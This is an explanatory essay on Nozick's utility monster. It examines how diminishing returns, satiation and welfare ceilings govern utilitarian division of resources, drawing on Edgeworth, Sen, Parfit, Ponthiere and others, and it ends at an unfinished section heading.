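# Diminishing returns to resources and the utility monster

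## Nozick's monster and how utilitarianism divides resources

The utility monster is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act or policy is the one that produces the largest sum of welfare, no matter who enjoys it. Welfare means how well things go for a being; older writers call it utility, pleasure or satisfaction.

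Nozick spent only two sentences on the case, on page 41. He imagined beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Each sacrifice then raises total welfare, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else end up "in the monster's maw". Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable. The result follows from addition alone, even if the monster isn't wicked and the utilitarian has the facts right. *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (Conversable Economist, 2019) includes related cases from the same book. Maximizing average welfare would let a person kill everyone else if doing so made him ecstatic. Maximizing total welfare seems to permit killing someone so long as an equally happy replacement appears at once. In each case, individuals lose everything, but the total or average does not fall.

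Nozick's passage is about sacrifices in general, but later writers usually put the case in terms of resources, meaning anything scarce and divisible, such as money, food or energy. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* describes a being that converts resources into wellbeing more efficiently than ordinary people do, "with no upper limit". The objection then depends on how much good another unit does for a being that already has a great many, a question economists had studied for a century before Nozick. Nozick's word "any" implies that however much the monster has already received, it gains more from the next sacrifice than the victim loses. Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can really imagine such a being, but even someone who can may ask what its returns to resources would have to be.

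### The rule for a fixed stock

Suppose a planner has a fixed stock of resources to divide and wants the largest total welfare. She compares people's marginal welfare, which is the welfare one more unit would add given what a person already has. If a unit adds 4 to one person's welfare and would add 7 to another's, moving it raises the total by 3. She keeps moving units until no such gain remains. At that point marginal welfare is the same for everyone who holds any of the stock, and a person whose first unit would add less than this common level holds nothing. If W(x) is the welfare a person gets from x units and W′(x) is its rate of increase, the best division between two people who both hold some of the stock satisfies W′₁(x₁) = W′₂(x₂).

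Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, illustrates the same rule by dividing a cake among people who each get utility only from their own slice, with each additional bit adding less. When a resource comes in indivisible units, marginal utilities may be only roughly equal, and the test is that no further transfer would give the receiver more utility than the giver loses.

Suppose the planner has ten units to divide between two people, Ann and Ben. For each of them, the first unit adds 10 to welfare, the second 9, the third 8, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. The planner gives the first unit to Ann and the second to Ben, because his first unit adds 10 while a second for Ann would add only 9, and keeps alternating. Each ends with five units and a welfare of 40, for a total of 80. A six-four split yields a total of 79, and giving all ten units to one person yields 55.

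Now suppose Ben gets twice as much welfare as Ann from every unit: 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2. He has a multiplier of 2, since at equal holdings his marginal welfare is double Ann's. The planner gives him seven units and Ann three. Ben's seventh unit and Ann's third each add 8, so moving a unit either way would lower the total. That total is 125, compared with 120 for equal shares and only 110 if Ben got everything. This rule gives more to the person who is better at converting resources into welfare, but how much more depends on how quickly his returns fall.

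### Equal shares among similar people

Utilitarians have long had a reputation as egalitarians, and the first example, with Ann and Ben, shows why. In *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, Guidi traces that dictum, which John Stuart Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham, through a line of economists who treated distributing happiness and distributing the means of happiness as closely related problems. Diminishing returns link the two problems. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou argued that if two men are "of similar temperament", moving income from the relatively rich one to the relatively poor one must increase total satisfaction, because it serves more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones.

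In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth worked out how utilitarianism would divide resources among people who differ in their capacity for pleasure. His first postulate was that pleasure increases at a decreasing rate as its means increase. He imagined handing out the means in small increments to people who all start with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The first increment goes to someone with the highest capacity for pleasure. The next goes to another person of the same capacity, because the first recipient would now gain less from it. Once everyone in that top group has enough for their returns to fall to the level of the group below, the lower group begins to receive increments too. People with equal capacities therefore get equal shares, and "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

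Edgeworth argued that if having nothing at all means infinite pain, the best division approaches equality as resources shrink, even among unequals, as in a famine.

Two years later Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, compared the problem to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency to get the most energy. He called one engine more efficient than another if it yields more total energy from the same quantity of fuel, and asked whether the more efficient engine should always get more fuel. On that definition, it need not. Suppose one engine yields 100 from its first unit of fuel and 1 from each later unit, while another yields 10 from every unit. The first engine yields more in total at every quantity up to ten units, but the way to get the most energy from ten units is to give it one and the other engine nine.

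Edgeworth supposed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and he saw this as a utilitarian justification for privileges of rank, talent and the male sex. Few readers would now accept these conclusions. He had no measurements, and he himself wrote of "supposed" differences. The logic does not depend on these examples, but they show how easily people can benefit from claiming a superior capacity for pleasure.

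In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner argued for equal division on the grounds that, although people differ in how well they turn income into satisfaction, nobody can tell who does it better. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, reports as an elegant proof Lerner's result that equal division maximizes probable total satisfaction if marginal utility declines for each individual. The second version of the Ann and Ben example shows why. Suppose the planner knows that one of the two has the doubled schedule but not which. Equal shares yield 120 for certain. A seven-three split yields 125 if she guesses right and 103 if she guesses wrong, so on even odds she expects 114. A step away from equality is as likely to help as to harm, but the harm is larger because it takes units from someone who would still benefit a lot from them.

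Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, found five assumptions that this proof needs:

- satisfactions are comparable between people and can be added;
- each person's satisfaction depends on his own income alone;
- income, where it is unequal, is statistically independent of the capacity to enjoy it;
- marginal utility diminishes;
- the total to be divided does not depend on how it is divided.

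Lerner knew that the last assumption is false, since people who cannot keep what they earn may produce less, and he allowed a compromise with incentives. The assumption that income is independent of capacity rests on ignorance of people's capacities, and Friedman challenged it. He argued that talk of capacities is empty unless someone could in principle measure them. He then imagined that someone did, and found a hundred Americans who were such efficient "pleasure machines" that each would need ten thousand times the income of the next most efficient person to maximize total satisfaction. He asked whether Lerner would accept that distribution. Friedman, who credited the argument to Henry Simons's *Personal Income Taxation* (1938), thought the case discredited maximizing satisfaction as a goal and suggested that equality was the more fundamental value.

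Friedman's example is a utility monster in all but name, a generation before Nozick. His hundred pleasure machines, with ten thousand shares each, would hold a million shares between them. If the other 140 million or so Americans of the time were roughly alike, the hundred would have less than one per cent of the national income. The inequality would be extreme, but everyone else would hardly notice the loss. Nozick's case needs resource absorption, in which nearly everything goes to one being or group and the others keep only a small fraction of an equal share. Friedman's example would reach that point only if there were far more pleasure machines or their advantage were far greater.

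### The pleasure-wizard

Sen's objection is about fairness between two people and doesn't depend on such extreme cases. Person A is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as person B, a "pleasure-wizard". The utilitarian planner gives B the larger income. A is then doubly worse off, with less income and less utility from any given amount of it. The seven-three division between Ben and Ann is an example. Ben ends with a welfare of 98 and Ann with 27, while equal shares would have left them at 80 and 40.

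Sen acknowledged that a person with low total welfare may still have high marginal welfare. If A gained more than B from an extra unit at equal incomes, the utilitarian would give A more. Sen's criticism concerns people who are at a disadvantage in both total and marginal welfare. It requires only that their disadvantage should carry some weight, not that the worse off should always come first, and the utilitarian sum gives that disadvantage no weight. When people are identical, the utilitarian division does give them equal welfare, but Sen called this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because it is an accident of their having the same returns.

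He also answered a possible defence of the rule, in which an economist defines utility so that equal marginal utility simply means equal moral importance. On that definition the planner can never favour the wrong person, but this is because the rule has hardly any content. The wizard is a problem only if his pleasure is a fact about him that observers could establish before deciding what he is owed, and the same is true of Nozick's monster.

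### Four shapes of return

A being's share therefore depends on how its marginal welfare changes as it gets more resources. On a graph with resources along the bottom and total welfare up the side, marginal welfare at any point is the slope of the curve.

Under constant returns, each further unit adds as much as the one before, so the curve is a straight line. Suppose each unit adds 11 for Ben, while Ann keeps her original schedule, in which her best unit adds 10. Ben now receives all ten units, and he would receive all ten million if there were that many. An advantage of one tenth over Ann's best unit is enough, because Ben's gain per unit never falls.

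Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of a resource adds less than the one before, though it may always add something. Suppose the first unit adds 10, the second 10/2, the third 10/3, and so on. The total has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. It takes more than twelve thousand units to pass 100 and about 272 million to pass 200.

Satiation is the point at which further resources add no welfare, or next to none. Ann reaches it quickly on her original schedule. Her tenth unit adds 1, and any further units would add nothing.

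A ceiling is the limit on the welfare a being could get from any amount of resources. Ann's ceiling is 55, and she reaches it at ten units. Welfare can also approach a ceiling without ever reaching it. If the units add 10, then 5, then 2.5, each half the last, the total approaches 20. Ten units bring it to 19.98, which for any practical purpose is satiation. This schedule and the one without a ceiling both begin with 10 and 5, so an observer may learn very little from a being's first few units about where its welfare would end up.

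Returns can also increase for a while, and then the utilitarian case for equal shares fails even between two identical people. If a person's first unit of resources adds 1 to their utility, the second adds 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth, giving all ten units to one of them yields a total of 55, while equal shares yield 30. Edgeworth considered the possibility that greater means open up new kinds of pleasure, such as travel, and conceded that even people equally capable of pleasure might then not all receive equal means.

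Diminishing returns concern how much welfare a being gets from resources. Utilitarians reject prioritarianism, the separate claim that welfare itself matters less morally when it goes to someone already well off.

Under these definitions, a being that becomes fully satiated in a resource cannot get unbounded welfare from it. If it is satiated after a million units, two million units give it the same finite welfare as one million. Describing the monster as satiated yet unbounded in its capacity for welfare can still mean one of two things. Its returns may diminish without ever reaching zero, as on the curve that needs 272 million units to pass 200, in which case it is never fully satiated. Or it may have a capacity for welfare that resources cannot fulfil. Edgeworth mentioned a human version of this second case, the suggestion that the pleasures of affection and virtue do not come from "pleasure-stuff"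 and so do not increase with it. Someone rich in such pleasures could be far happier than his neighbours and still gain less than they do from another loaf of bread. Edgeworth thought the case improbable, but he recognized that the higher total would then bear mainly on the theory of population, and the larger increments on the distribution of means.

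## What makes a being a monster: its level of welfare or its response to resources

Edgeworth's distinction between a high total and large increments also separates two accounts of what makes a being a utility monster. Derek Parfit argued that the monster would need an immensely good life, and that nobody can imagine such a life. The economist Gregory Ponthiere replied that a being's welfare only has to respond strongly enough to resources, however good or bad its life is. If Ponthiere is right, a monster could be miserable, and Parfit's doubts might not apply to it.

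### Parfit's argument from imagination

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished two ways an imagined case can be impossible. A deeply impossible case would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature. A technically impossible case would require only different circumstances, such as more plentiful resources. He saw two grounds for challenging deeply impossible cases. We may be unable to imagine what they involve, and some people hold that moral principles need to be acceptable only in the real world.

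On page 389, Parfit called Nozick's monster a deep impossibility. Suppose that several billion people get starvation rations and the monster gets everything else. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve all of these people's wretchedness. Parfit reasoned that if this division still produces the greatest sum of happiness, the monster's life must be millions of times better than any we have come across. He asked readers to think of the luckiest person they know and then of a life a million times as much worth living. The gap would have to resemble the one between the best human lives and the life of a barely conscious creature, such as an oyster. He concluded that we cannot imagine the monster's life "even in the dimmest way", and that this casts doubt on the example's force.

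Parfit added that utilitarians might reply that if we really could imagine such a life, we might no longer find Nozick's objection persuasive. The monster would be something like a god, and we might begin to doubt that we have a right to equality with it, much as we do not think lower animals have a right to equality with us. Parfit granted this reply some force, but wrote that even a deep impossibility may provide a partial test of a moral principle.

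Parfit (1986) took a firmer position two years later in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, concluding that the monster is not a good objection because we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine. In both works he contrasted the monster with a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living, which he thought we can imagine.

The essay also makes the structure of Parfit's argument clearer. It first describes the monster by his response to resources, as someone who would gain more happiness than we would lose whenever he receives any of our resources. Parfit then infers that, if giving such a being everything produced the greatest sum, his life would have to be millions of times as good as ours.

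### A monster worse off than its victim

In *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2024), Ponthiere reads Parfit's argument as assuming that a utility monster must have a high quality of life, and rejects that assumption. He notes that Nozick discusses the monster in a chapter on the moral limits of state action. Nozick's target was the idea that a state may make one person suffer to spare another greater suffering, and that idea does not depend on how well off either person is. Ponthiere therefore proposes a "purely marginalist" account, on which a being is a monster because of its marginal welfare alone.

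Ponthiere illustrates the point with a cake and two people, A and B. A's welfare rises steeply with the amount of cake and B's rises only gently, so the utilitarian division gives A almost all of it. He then subtracts a constant from A's welfare at every quantity of cake, which lowers A's curve without changing its slope at any point. Since the planner compares slopes, she divides the cake as before. A still gets almost all of it but now ends up worse off than B.

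The earlier example of Ann and Ben works the same way. With his doubled schedule, Ben gets seven of the ten units and a welfare of 98, while Ann gets three units and a welfare of 27. Suppose that Ben also has a painful illness that lowers his welfare by 100 whatever he receives. His welfare is then −2, well below Ann's. The seven-three split yields a total of 25, equal shares would yield 20, and giving Ben everything would yield 10. Every total has fallen by 100, so their order has not changed.

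A high level of welfare is therefore not logically necessary for a large share of resources, nor is it sufficient. A LessWrong commenter on the post *Humans are utility monsters* understood the monster as an entity that can be in a state more valuable than a billion humans combined. But a being might reach such a state with its first unit of resources and gain nothing from a second. The planner would then give it one unit and divide the rest among everyone else.

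### How much the monster takes

Saying that the monster's welfare is "more sensitive" to resources leaves open at what holdings to make the comparison, since marginal welfare changes as people receive more. Ponthiere makes the idea precise by asking how much the utilitarian division leaves to everyone else. Let X be the stock, N the number of ordinary people, and M the candidate for monster. An equal share is X/(1+N). Let S, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be the fraction of an equal share that each ordinary person retains. M is an S-utility monster if, for every ordinary person j,

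W′ₘ(X − NSX/(1+N)) ≥ W′ⱼ(SX/(1+N)).

The left side is M's marginal welfare when M holds everything except what the others retain. The right side is an ordinary person's marginal welfare when that person holds only the retained fraction. Ponthiere shows that, given diminishing returns, this inequality holds exactly when the utilitarian division leaves each ordinary person with at most a fraction S of an equal share.

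If a hundred units are divided among nine ordinary people and M, an equal share is ten. When S is 0.1, each ordinary person keeps one unit and M holds 91. M is a 0.1-utility monster if its ninety-first unit is worth at least as much to it as a first unit is to any of the others. If M meets this condition but the planner has given it fewer than 91 units, somebody else must hold more than one. M's marginal welfare is then higher than it would be at 91 units, and that person's is lower than it would be at one, so moving resources from that person to M raises total welfare. If M's ninety-first unit is worth less to it than a first unit is to somebody else, the planner can raise the total by moving some of M's resources to that person.

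M's last unit only has to be worth more than each of the nine people's units separately, not more than all nine put together. Ponthiere notes that the same holds if there are millions of people instead of nine.

The definition covers both mild and extreme cases. When Ben gets seven units and Ann three, Ann gets 0.6 of an equal share, so Ben is a 0.6-utility monster. If Ben instead has constant returns of 11 per unit, he is a 0-utility monster, because even his tenth unit adds more than Ann's first.

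Ponthiere thinks it too narrow to reserve the word "monster" for the case where S is 0 and the others get nothing, because leaving everyone a tiny amount would be no less monstrous. Requiring S to be 0 would also exclude every being with finite marginal welfare if a person with nothing would gain without limit from the first tiny amount, as Edgeworth supposed when he equated having nothing with infinite pain. The planner would always provide those tiny amounts first, so such a being would not count as a monster even if everyone else had to live on them. In Parfit's own description, people keep their starvation rations, so S is slightly above 0 there too. Ponthiere says that how small S must be for the division to be objectionable is an ethical question.

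S measures what people retain of their resources, which can differ greatly from what they retain of their welfare. Suppose Ann and Ben share ten million units, Ann has her original schedule, and Ben gets 5.5 from every unit. Ann receives five units, each of which adds at least 6 to her welfare, and Ben receives the rest. She retains one millionth of an equal share, yet her welfare is 40 out of a possible 55.

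### Adding up the monster's gains

The cake example shows that the monster's level of welfare makes no difference to the division. It does not follow that Parfit's argument fails, because marginal welfare adds up. A being's total welfare is what it has with no resources plus the sum of everything that each unit adds:

Wₘ(x) = Wₘ(0) + ∫ W′ₘ(t) dt, taking the integral from 0 to x.

Suppose that eight billion people all have Ann's schedule, and that the stock is forty billion units, five for each of them. One other being gets 11 from every unit, however many it has, which is a tenth more than an ordinary person gets from their best unit. With five units, its welfare would be 55, the highest an ordinary person can reach. But the planner gives it all forty billion units, which raises its welfare to 440 billion, eight billion times that maximum.

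Parfit can accept a purely marginalist definition and still reach his conclusion, because an unremarkable gain per unit, sustained over the resources of a whole planet, adds up to a life beyond anything we can picture. Ponthiere grants that people with vastly higher welfare than the rest of us will probably never exist, but says that this doesn't settle whether monsters exist. That seems too quick for a single monster among billions, because its gains would add up to that same extreme level of welfare.

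The argument does not depend on constant returns. If leaving billions of people in want produces a larger sum of welfare than equal shares would, the monster must gain more over its equal share than all the others lose together. With eight billion others, its gain must exceed eight billion times their average loss. If falling to starvation rations took from each person only a thousandth of the value of a good life, the monster's gain would have to be worth more than eight million good lives, so Parfit's "millions" is, if anything, an understatement.

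Nozick's condition is stronger because his monsters gain *enormously* more from each sacrifice than others lose, whereas Ponthiere's is met even if the monster's last unit is worth only as much to it as to anyone else. If the monster gained a thousand times as much as others lost, the sum would be a thousand times larger still.

This calculation gives the amount by which the monster's welfare must rise, but Ponthiere can still choose the level from which it rises. Subtracting a constant from the monster's welfare lowers Wₘ(0) in the formula without changing the integral. To make the monster in the example no better off at the end than its victims, who have no resources and a welfare of zero, we would have to subtract 440 billion. Before it received anything, its welfare would then be as far below zero as the combined welfare of eight billion of the best ordinary lives is above it. Such suffering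 is no easier to imagine than the godlike life. The difficulty is less apparent in the cake example because there are only two people, so the monster's gain has to exceed only one person's loss.

Parfit's argument can therefore be restated without any claim about levels of welfare. A single being that could absorb the resources of billions of people would need an unimaginably wide range of welfare. Ponthiere's criticism does not refute this version. He agrees in a footnote that a lone monster cannot exist, although he rejects Parfit's reason, and he goes on to look for monsters among large groups of long-lived people.

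The restated argument is weaker when there are fewer victims. If the same being lives on an island with nine people who have Ann's schedule, and they divide fifty units equally, each person has a welfare of 40 and the monster has 55. If the monster takes everything, it gains 495 and the others lose 360 in total. Its welfare is then 550, ten times that of the best ordinary life. That may be hard to imagine, but not as hard as it would be for an oyster to imagine being human. Nozick wrote that "we all" would be sacrificed, but leaving nine people with nothing would also be a problem for utilitarianism.

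### Where the level of welfare still counts

A utilitarian planner can ignore the monster's level of welfare, but someone judging how she divides resources may not want to. Chappell imagines a monster that starts from massive suffering and converts resources into relief. He argues that our intuitions may then reverse, and in a blog post about the paper, *Num Nums* (2021), he writes that offering this monster significant relief plausibly should outweigh smaller harms or benefits to others. This monster can be as efficient as Nozick's, differing only in its starting level of welfare, and utilitarianism would then divide resources in the same way.

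Chappell suggests that we react differently to the two monsters because of standard prioritarian intuitions, on which a benefit seems to matter more the worse off its recipient is. If so, Ponthiere's lowered curve creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the monster against utilitarianism. It means that a monster no longer needs high welfare, but a person in agony who receives most of the cake because it relieves her seems more like someone who needs help than a threat to others. Nozick's objection is strongest when the monster is already doing very well, and Parfit says we cannot imagine such a monster when it has billions of victims.

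Chappell relies on our intuition that the sufferer should come first, but that intuition may be no more reliable than Nozick's. If we cannot imagine a life eight billion times better than the best of ours, we probably cannot imagine suffering on that scale either. The comparison works better with a less extreme monster, because we then have some grasp of both lives.

### Competing definitions

Other writers include the shape of the monster's returns in its definition. The Daily Omnivore's *Utility Monster* (2013), a short popular entry, describes a being that gets at least as much utility from each additional unit as from its first. Its returns are constant or increasing, while those of ordinary people diminish. This definition doesn't compare how much utility the monster and other people get from a unit. A being that got a steady 0.5 from every unit would fit, but if ten units were divided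 between it and Ann, it would receive none, because even her tenth adds 1. It would receive units only if there were more than ten to divide.

Barta (2021), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, combines shape and height in his "universal" monster, which has greater marginal utility than all other persons in all situations. He models it with a steep straight line, meaning high constant returns. An appendix gives the condition as an inequality between the monster's marginal utility and everyone else's at each quantity x. If x is the amount each of them holds, this is too weak to guarantee that the monster takes everything. Ben with his doubled schedule satisfies it at every quantity, yet he receives only seven units out of ten. The monster takes everything only if its *last* unit adds more utility than anyone else's *first*, which is Ponthiere's condition with S at 0. A steep enough straight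 line meets that condition for a stock of any size.

Barta gives the real-world example of a person with an opening, or stoma, in the stomach that lets food out as it accumulates. Such a person could go on enjoying food without ever feeling full. The example shows how a being might lose one source of satiation, but the stoma doesn't make each mouthful more pleasurable. A hungry person's first meal would surely add more welfare than another meal for the eater with the stoma. This eater seems closer to what Barta calls a "sub-optimal" monster, whose returns are constant but low. Resources go to other people first, until their marginal welfare falls to the monster's rate, and then the rest goes to the monster.

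Barta also describes monsters with diminishing returns, such as a race of giants who get as much nutrition from a pound of food as two miniature humans do. Both races can eat their fill if there is enough food, and Barta finds the resulting inequality acceptable. He would rule out the universal monster partly because constant returns lead to infinite utility, which he thinks is impossible in a finite mind. With a fixed stock of resources, though, the monster's utility stays finite. It ends at 440 billion in the example above, which still raises Parfit's problem of size.

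The phrase "with no upper limit" in Chappell's definition of the monster has at least two readings. It may mean that the monster's welfare has no ceiling, which is compatible with returns that diminish very quickly. Suppose that everyone else has the earlier schedule of 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, while the monster gets twice as much welfare from each unit. Its welfare can grow without limit, yet the distribution that maximizes total welfare gives it only about twice as many units as each of the others. The phrase may instead mean that, however much the monster has already received, it would gain more welfare from the next unit than anyone else would. Nozick's objection depends on this second, far stronger claim.

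Participants in online discussions have disagreed about whether the definition should mention diminishing returns. Some define a monster as a being whose marginal welfare increases as it consumes more. One participant objected that this requirement had no source, and that a monster need only get more from resources than anyone else does, whether its returns rise or fall. Ponthiere's definition supports the objection to the extent that he assumes diminishing returns for everyone, including the monster.

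The size of the stock explains much of the disagreement. Suppose that Ben's first unit adds 30, his second 29.9, and each later unit 0.1 less than the one before. His returns diminish, but his 200th unit still adds 10.1, more than Ann's first, so he takes everything as long as the stock is no larger than 200 units. For him to take everything from a stock of any size, his marginal welfare may fall but must always stay above 10. Constant returns above 10 would meet this condition, and so would returns that fall from 30 towards 11 without reaching it. The condition is weaker if Ann may keep a small fraction of an equal share, because Ben's last unit then only has to add more than she would gain from another unit at that holding. How much weaker depends on how fast returns fall for each of them.

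## Whether diminishing returns stop a monster from absorbing resources

A common first response to the utility monster is that it must get full eventually. This came up in the comments on *Humans are utility monsters*, a LessWrong post arguing that people already treat their own species as a monster in relation to other animals. One commenter claimed that diminishing returns don't matter because the monster's utility is much larger than anybody else's. Another replied by imagining a utilitarian dividing dollars between a monster and some nematodes, which are tiny worms. The monster gets more from a dollar than a nematode does, and its returns diminish more slowly, but they do diminish. At first the monster gets every dollar. Once its gain from another dollar has fallen to what a nematode would gain from its first, the utilitarian starts giving to both, in whatever proportion keeps their marginal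 welfare equal.

This commenter concluded that the monster has stopped being a utility monster because it no longer gets everything. It still gets more than the nematodes, but only in the way a starving person gets food before someone who has just eaten.

On *Talk:Utility monster*, the discussion page for Wikipedia's article, an editor called Turidoth had made a similar case in 2007. Turidoth argued that as the monster takes more, its own efficiency goes down and everyone else's goes up. Someone objected that the monster would also value resources more as they ran short. Turidoth replied that when someone eats a plate of french fries, each fry gives the eater less than the last, while the eater's friends want the remaining fries more and more. This answer is right because a being's marginal welfare depends on how much that being already has, and the monster already has plenty.

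The nematode argument correctly describes the utilitarian procedure, which applies the rule of equal marginal welfare one dollar at a time. But it doesn't establish how much the monster receives before the sharing begins, or in what proportion the two sides share afterwards. The money might run out before the nematodes get their first dollar, or they might get one dollar for every trillion that goes to the monster.

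### More, everything and the price of food

Another commenter in the same thread noticed this gap and replied that giving the monster "more" could be almost as repugnant as giving it everything, depending on how much more. The commenter was not troubled by utility monsters, and thought they seem repugnant only because we are not told why they get so much from what they consume. Ponthiere's definition does not require the monster to take everything, since it counts a being as a monster even if others keep a small fraction of an equal share.

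Another objection concerned the use of dollars. Suppose a monster likes to eat, and each serving is as tasty to it as the one before. As it eats, food becomes scarcer and the price of a serving rises, so each dollar buys less and the monster has diminishing returns to money. But the nematodes, who enjoy food less, face the same price, so the resources never go to them.

Suppose the monster gets 10 units of utility from every serving, while a neighbour gets at most 4. When a serving costs one dollar, a dollar adds 10 units for the monster and at most 4 for the neighbour. When the price reaches ten dollars, a dollar adds 1 unit for the monster and at most 0.4 for the neighbour. The monster's return on a dollar has fallen by nine tenths, but it remains higher than the neighbour's, so the planner still gives the monster every dollar.

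The reply succeeds because the higher price affects both of them equally. If the monster ate only truffles and its neighbours ate only bread, its appetite would raise the price of truffles alone. With bread still at a dollar a serving, the planner would start buying bread once truffles cost more than $2.50, since a dollar spent on truffles would then add less than 4. So diminishing returns protect other people only if they are the monster's own, or at least come from costs that the others don't share. Resources are better measured in physical units from a fixed stock, so that rising prices don't confuse the matter.

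Some participants also suggested adding more monsters, but the size of a single monster's share is already far from obvious.

### One monster and eight billion people

Suppose eight billion people and one monster share eight billion units of resources, so an equal share is almost exactly one unit. Suppose also that each person's welfare is ln x, the natural logarithm of the number of units they hold, which makes their marginal welfare 1/x. A person then gains welfare at a rate of 1 per unit when they hold one unit, 2 when they hold half a unit, and 10 when they hold a tenth of a unit. Doubling a person's holding adds about 0.69 to their welfare, whether they are rich or poor. Someone with exactly one unit has a welfare of 0, but this zero point is arbitrary and does not affect the division.

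Consider first a monster with a high ceiling that it approaches quickly:

W(x) = 10⁶(1 − e^(−x)).

The monster's first unit of resources adds about 632,000 to its welfare, its second adds about 233,000, and each later unit adds about 37 per cent as much as the one before. Its welfare can never exceed a million. An ordinary person would have to double their holding almost one and a half million times to gain a million in welfare.

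The monster's marginal welfare is 10⁶e^(−x). The planner keeps feeding it until this falls to the marginal welfare of everyone else, which stays at almost exactly 1 because each of them gives up so little:

10⁶e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln 10⁶ ≈ 13.8.

The monster takes about 14 units out of eight billion, which brings its welfare to 999,999, one short of its ceiling. Each person gives up less than two billionths of a unit. The comparison with a starving person works well here, because the monster's need is urgent but takes very few resources to meet.

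Raising the ceiling hardly changes this. With a ceiling of a billion, the monster takes ln 10⁹, or about 21 units. Each thousandfold increase in the ceiling adds only seven more. To take half the stock, the monster would need a ceiling with about 1.7 billion digits.

Perhaps the ceiling is what saves everyone else, so now remove it. Let the monster's welfare be a·ln x, where the multiplier a is one million. Its welfare can then grow without limit. If the monster holds m units and each person holds p, the planner needs

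a/m = 1/p, so m = a·p.

The monster gets a million times as much as each person, but because there are eight billion people, its share of the total is a/(8 × 10⁹ + a) with a = 10⁶, or about 0.0125 per cent. Each person gives up about one part in 8,000 of an equal share.

If welfare is logarithmic in resources for both the monster and everyone else, the planner gives the monster as much as a million ordinary people combined. The monster would need a multiplier of eight billion to receive half of all resources, and about 790 billion to leave everyone else with a hundredth of an equal share each. These fractions don't depend on the total amount of resources, so doubling the total would double everyone's holding, including the monster's.

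This monster's welfare has no upper limit, but that matters little in practice. Its million or so units give it a welfare of about 13.8 million, and all eight billion units would raise that only to 22.8 million. The planner stops giving it units long before then, because the people who would have to give up the remaining units need them much more.

### Constant returns at a modest rate

Now suppose that the monster gets only 10 from each unit, however many it has. Its first unit adds 10, compared with 632,000 for the quickly satiated monster. But the planner goes on giving it resources until everyone else's marginal welfare has risen to 10:

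1/p = 10, so p = 0.1.

Each person keeps a tenth of a unit. Together they hold 800 million units, and the monster gets the other 7.2 billion, or 90 per cent of the total. Only one of the two effects that Turidoth described applies here. Other people's marginal welfare rises as they lose resources, but the monster's never falls as it gains them. This rise keeps people from losing everything, but only after they have lost nine tenths of their share.

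The monster's share also increases as the world gets richer, even though nobody's capacity for welfare changes. Anyone who held more than a tenth of a unit would gain less than 10 from each further unit, so the planner gives all later growth to the monster. If the stock doubles, the monster has 95 per cent. If it grows tenfold, the monster has 99 per cent, and each person still has a tenth of a unit. In a much poorer world, with 800 million units or fewer to divide, the monster would get nothing, because every unit would do at least as much good among the eight billion people.

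The LessWrong post *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* describes Nozick's monster as a creature whose returns do not diminish, and concludes that a utilitarian would have no reason to share resources with anyone else. The earlier example of a monster with constant returns of 0.5 per unit showed that this conclusion is too strong. Among these eight billion people, that monster would get nothing until everyone had two units, and would then get all further growth. If the stock increased tenfold, the monster would have 80 per cent of it, but each person would also have twice as much as they started with.

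A ceiling on the monster's welfare need not prevent any of this. If the monster gets 10 units of welfare from each unit of resources up to the ten-billionth and nothing after that, its welfare can never exceed 100 billion. But there are only eight billion units of resources, so the planner divides them as if there were no ceiling, and the monster again takes 90 per cent. The ceiling helps other people only once the stock passes 10.8 billion units, because the monster is then satiated and everything further goes to them.

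Nor do the returns have to be constant. Compare two monsters whose welfare has the same ceiling of a trillion:

W(x) = 10¹²(1 − e^(−x)) and W(x) = 10¹²(1 − e^(−x/10¹¹)).

Both monsters have diminishing returns from the first unit, and their curves have the same shape, but the slow monster's curve is stretched a hundred billion times as far along the resource axis. The fast monster takes about 28 units. The slow one starts at only 10 per unit, but it is still gaining more than 9 per unit after seven billion units, and it takes 89 per cent of the stock. Diminishing returns and a ceiling of a trillion are therefore not enough to determine whether a monster would take 28 units or seven billion.

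An unsigned 2011 comment on the Wikipedia talk page has the same problem. Its writer argued that if computing power limits the size of a mind and therefore its experience, a monster in a finite universe will eventually reach its maximum. The writer added that if there were infinite resources for building the monster's brain, there would be infinite resources for everyone else too. The second point seems fair, since the monster could then consume resources without depriving anyone. But in a finite universe, the monster might not reach its maximum until the available resources are gone.

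Barta is similarly optimistic about what he calls "para-optimal" monsters, whose welfare levels off towards a limit. He thinks they leave other people close to their own best possible welfare. This is true if the supply of resources keeps growing, but it may have to grow a great deal. With the slow monster just described, the supply would have to grow almost thirtyfold before each person had the one unit that equal division would have given them at the start.

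Barta also argues that no moral theory can require a being to consume infinite resources, because nobody can do so. He then concedes that a defender of the monster could describe it as consuming everything available. Nozick's objection requires no more than that. Barta finds this finite version acceptable, arguing that it only puts available resources to their best use, but Nozick wanted his readers to reject that conclusion.

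A sufficiently *low* ceiling on the monster's total gain in welfare does rule out absorption. The monster in the example with constant returns ends up with 7.2 billion units, the last of which adds 10 to its welfare. If returns never increase, each earlier unit added at least as much, so the monster gained at least 72 billion in total. A being that can gain only a million, or even a billion, could never take 90 per cent of the resources from these eight billion people, however slowly it satiates. A ceiling of a million limits it to a million units at most, because the planner will not leave it any unit that adds less than 1. Whether a ceiling is low depends on the number of people and how much they would gain from the resources, and a million is very low for a population of eight billion.

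The enormous range of welfare that a lone monster would need, on the restated version of Parfit's argument, can still be finite.

### Equal curvature and the size of the advantage

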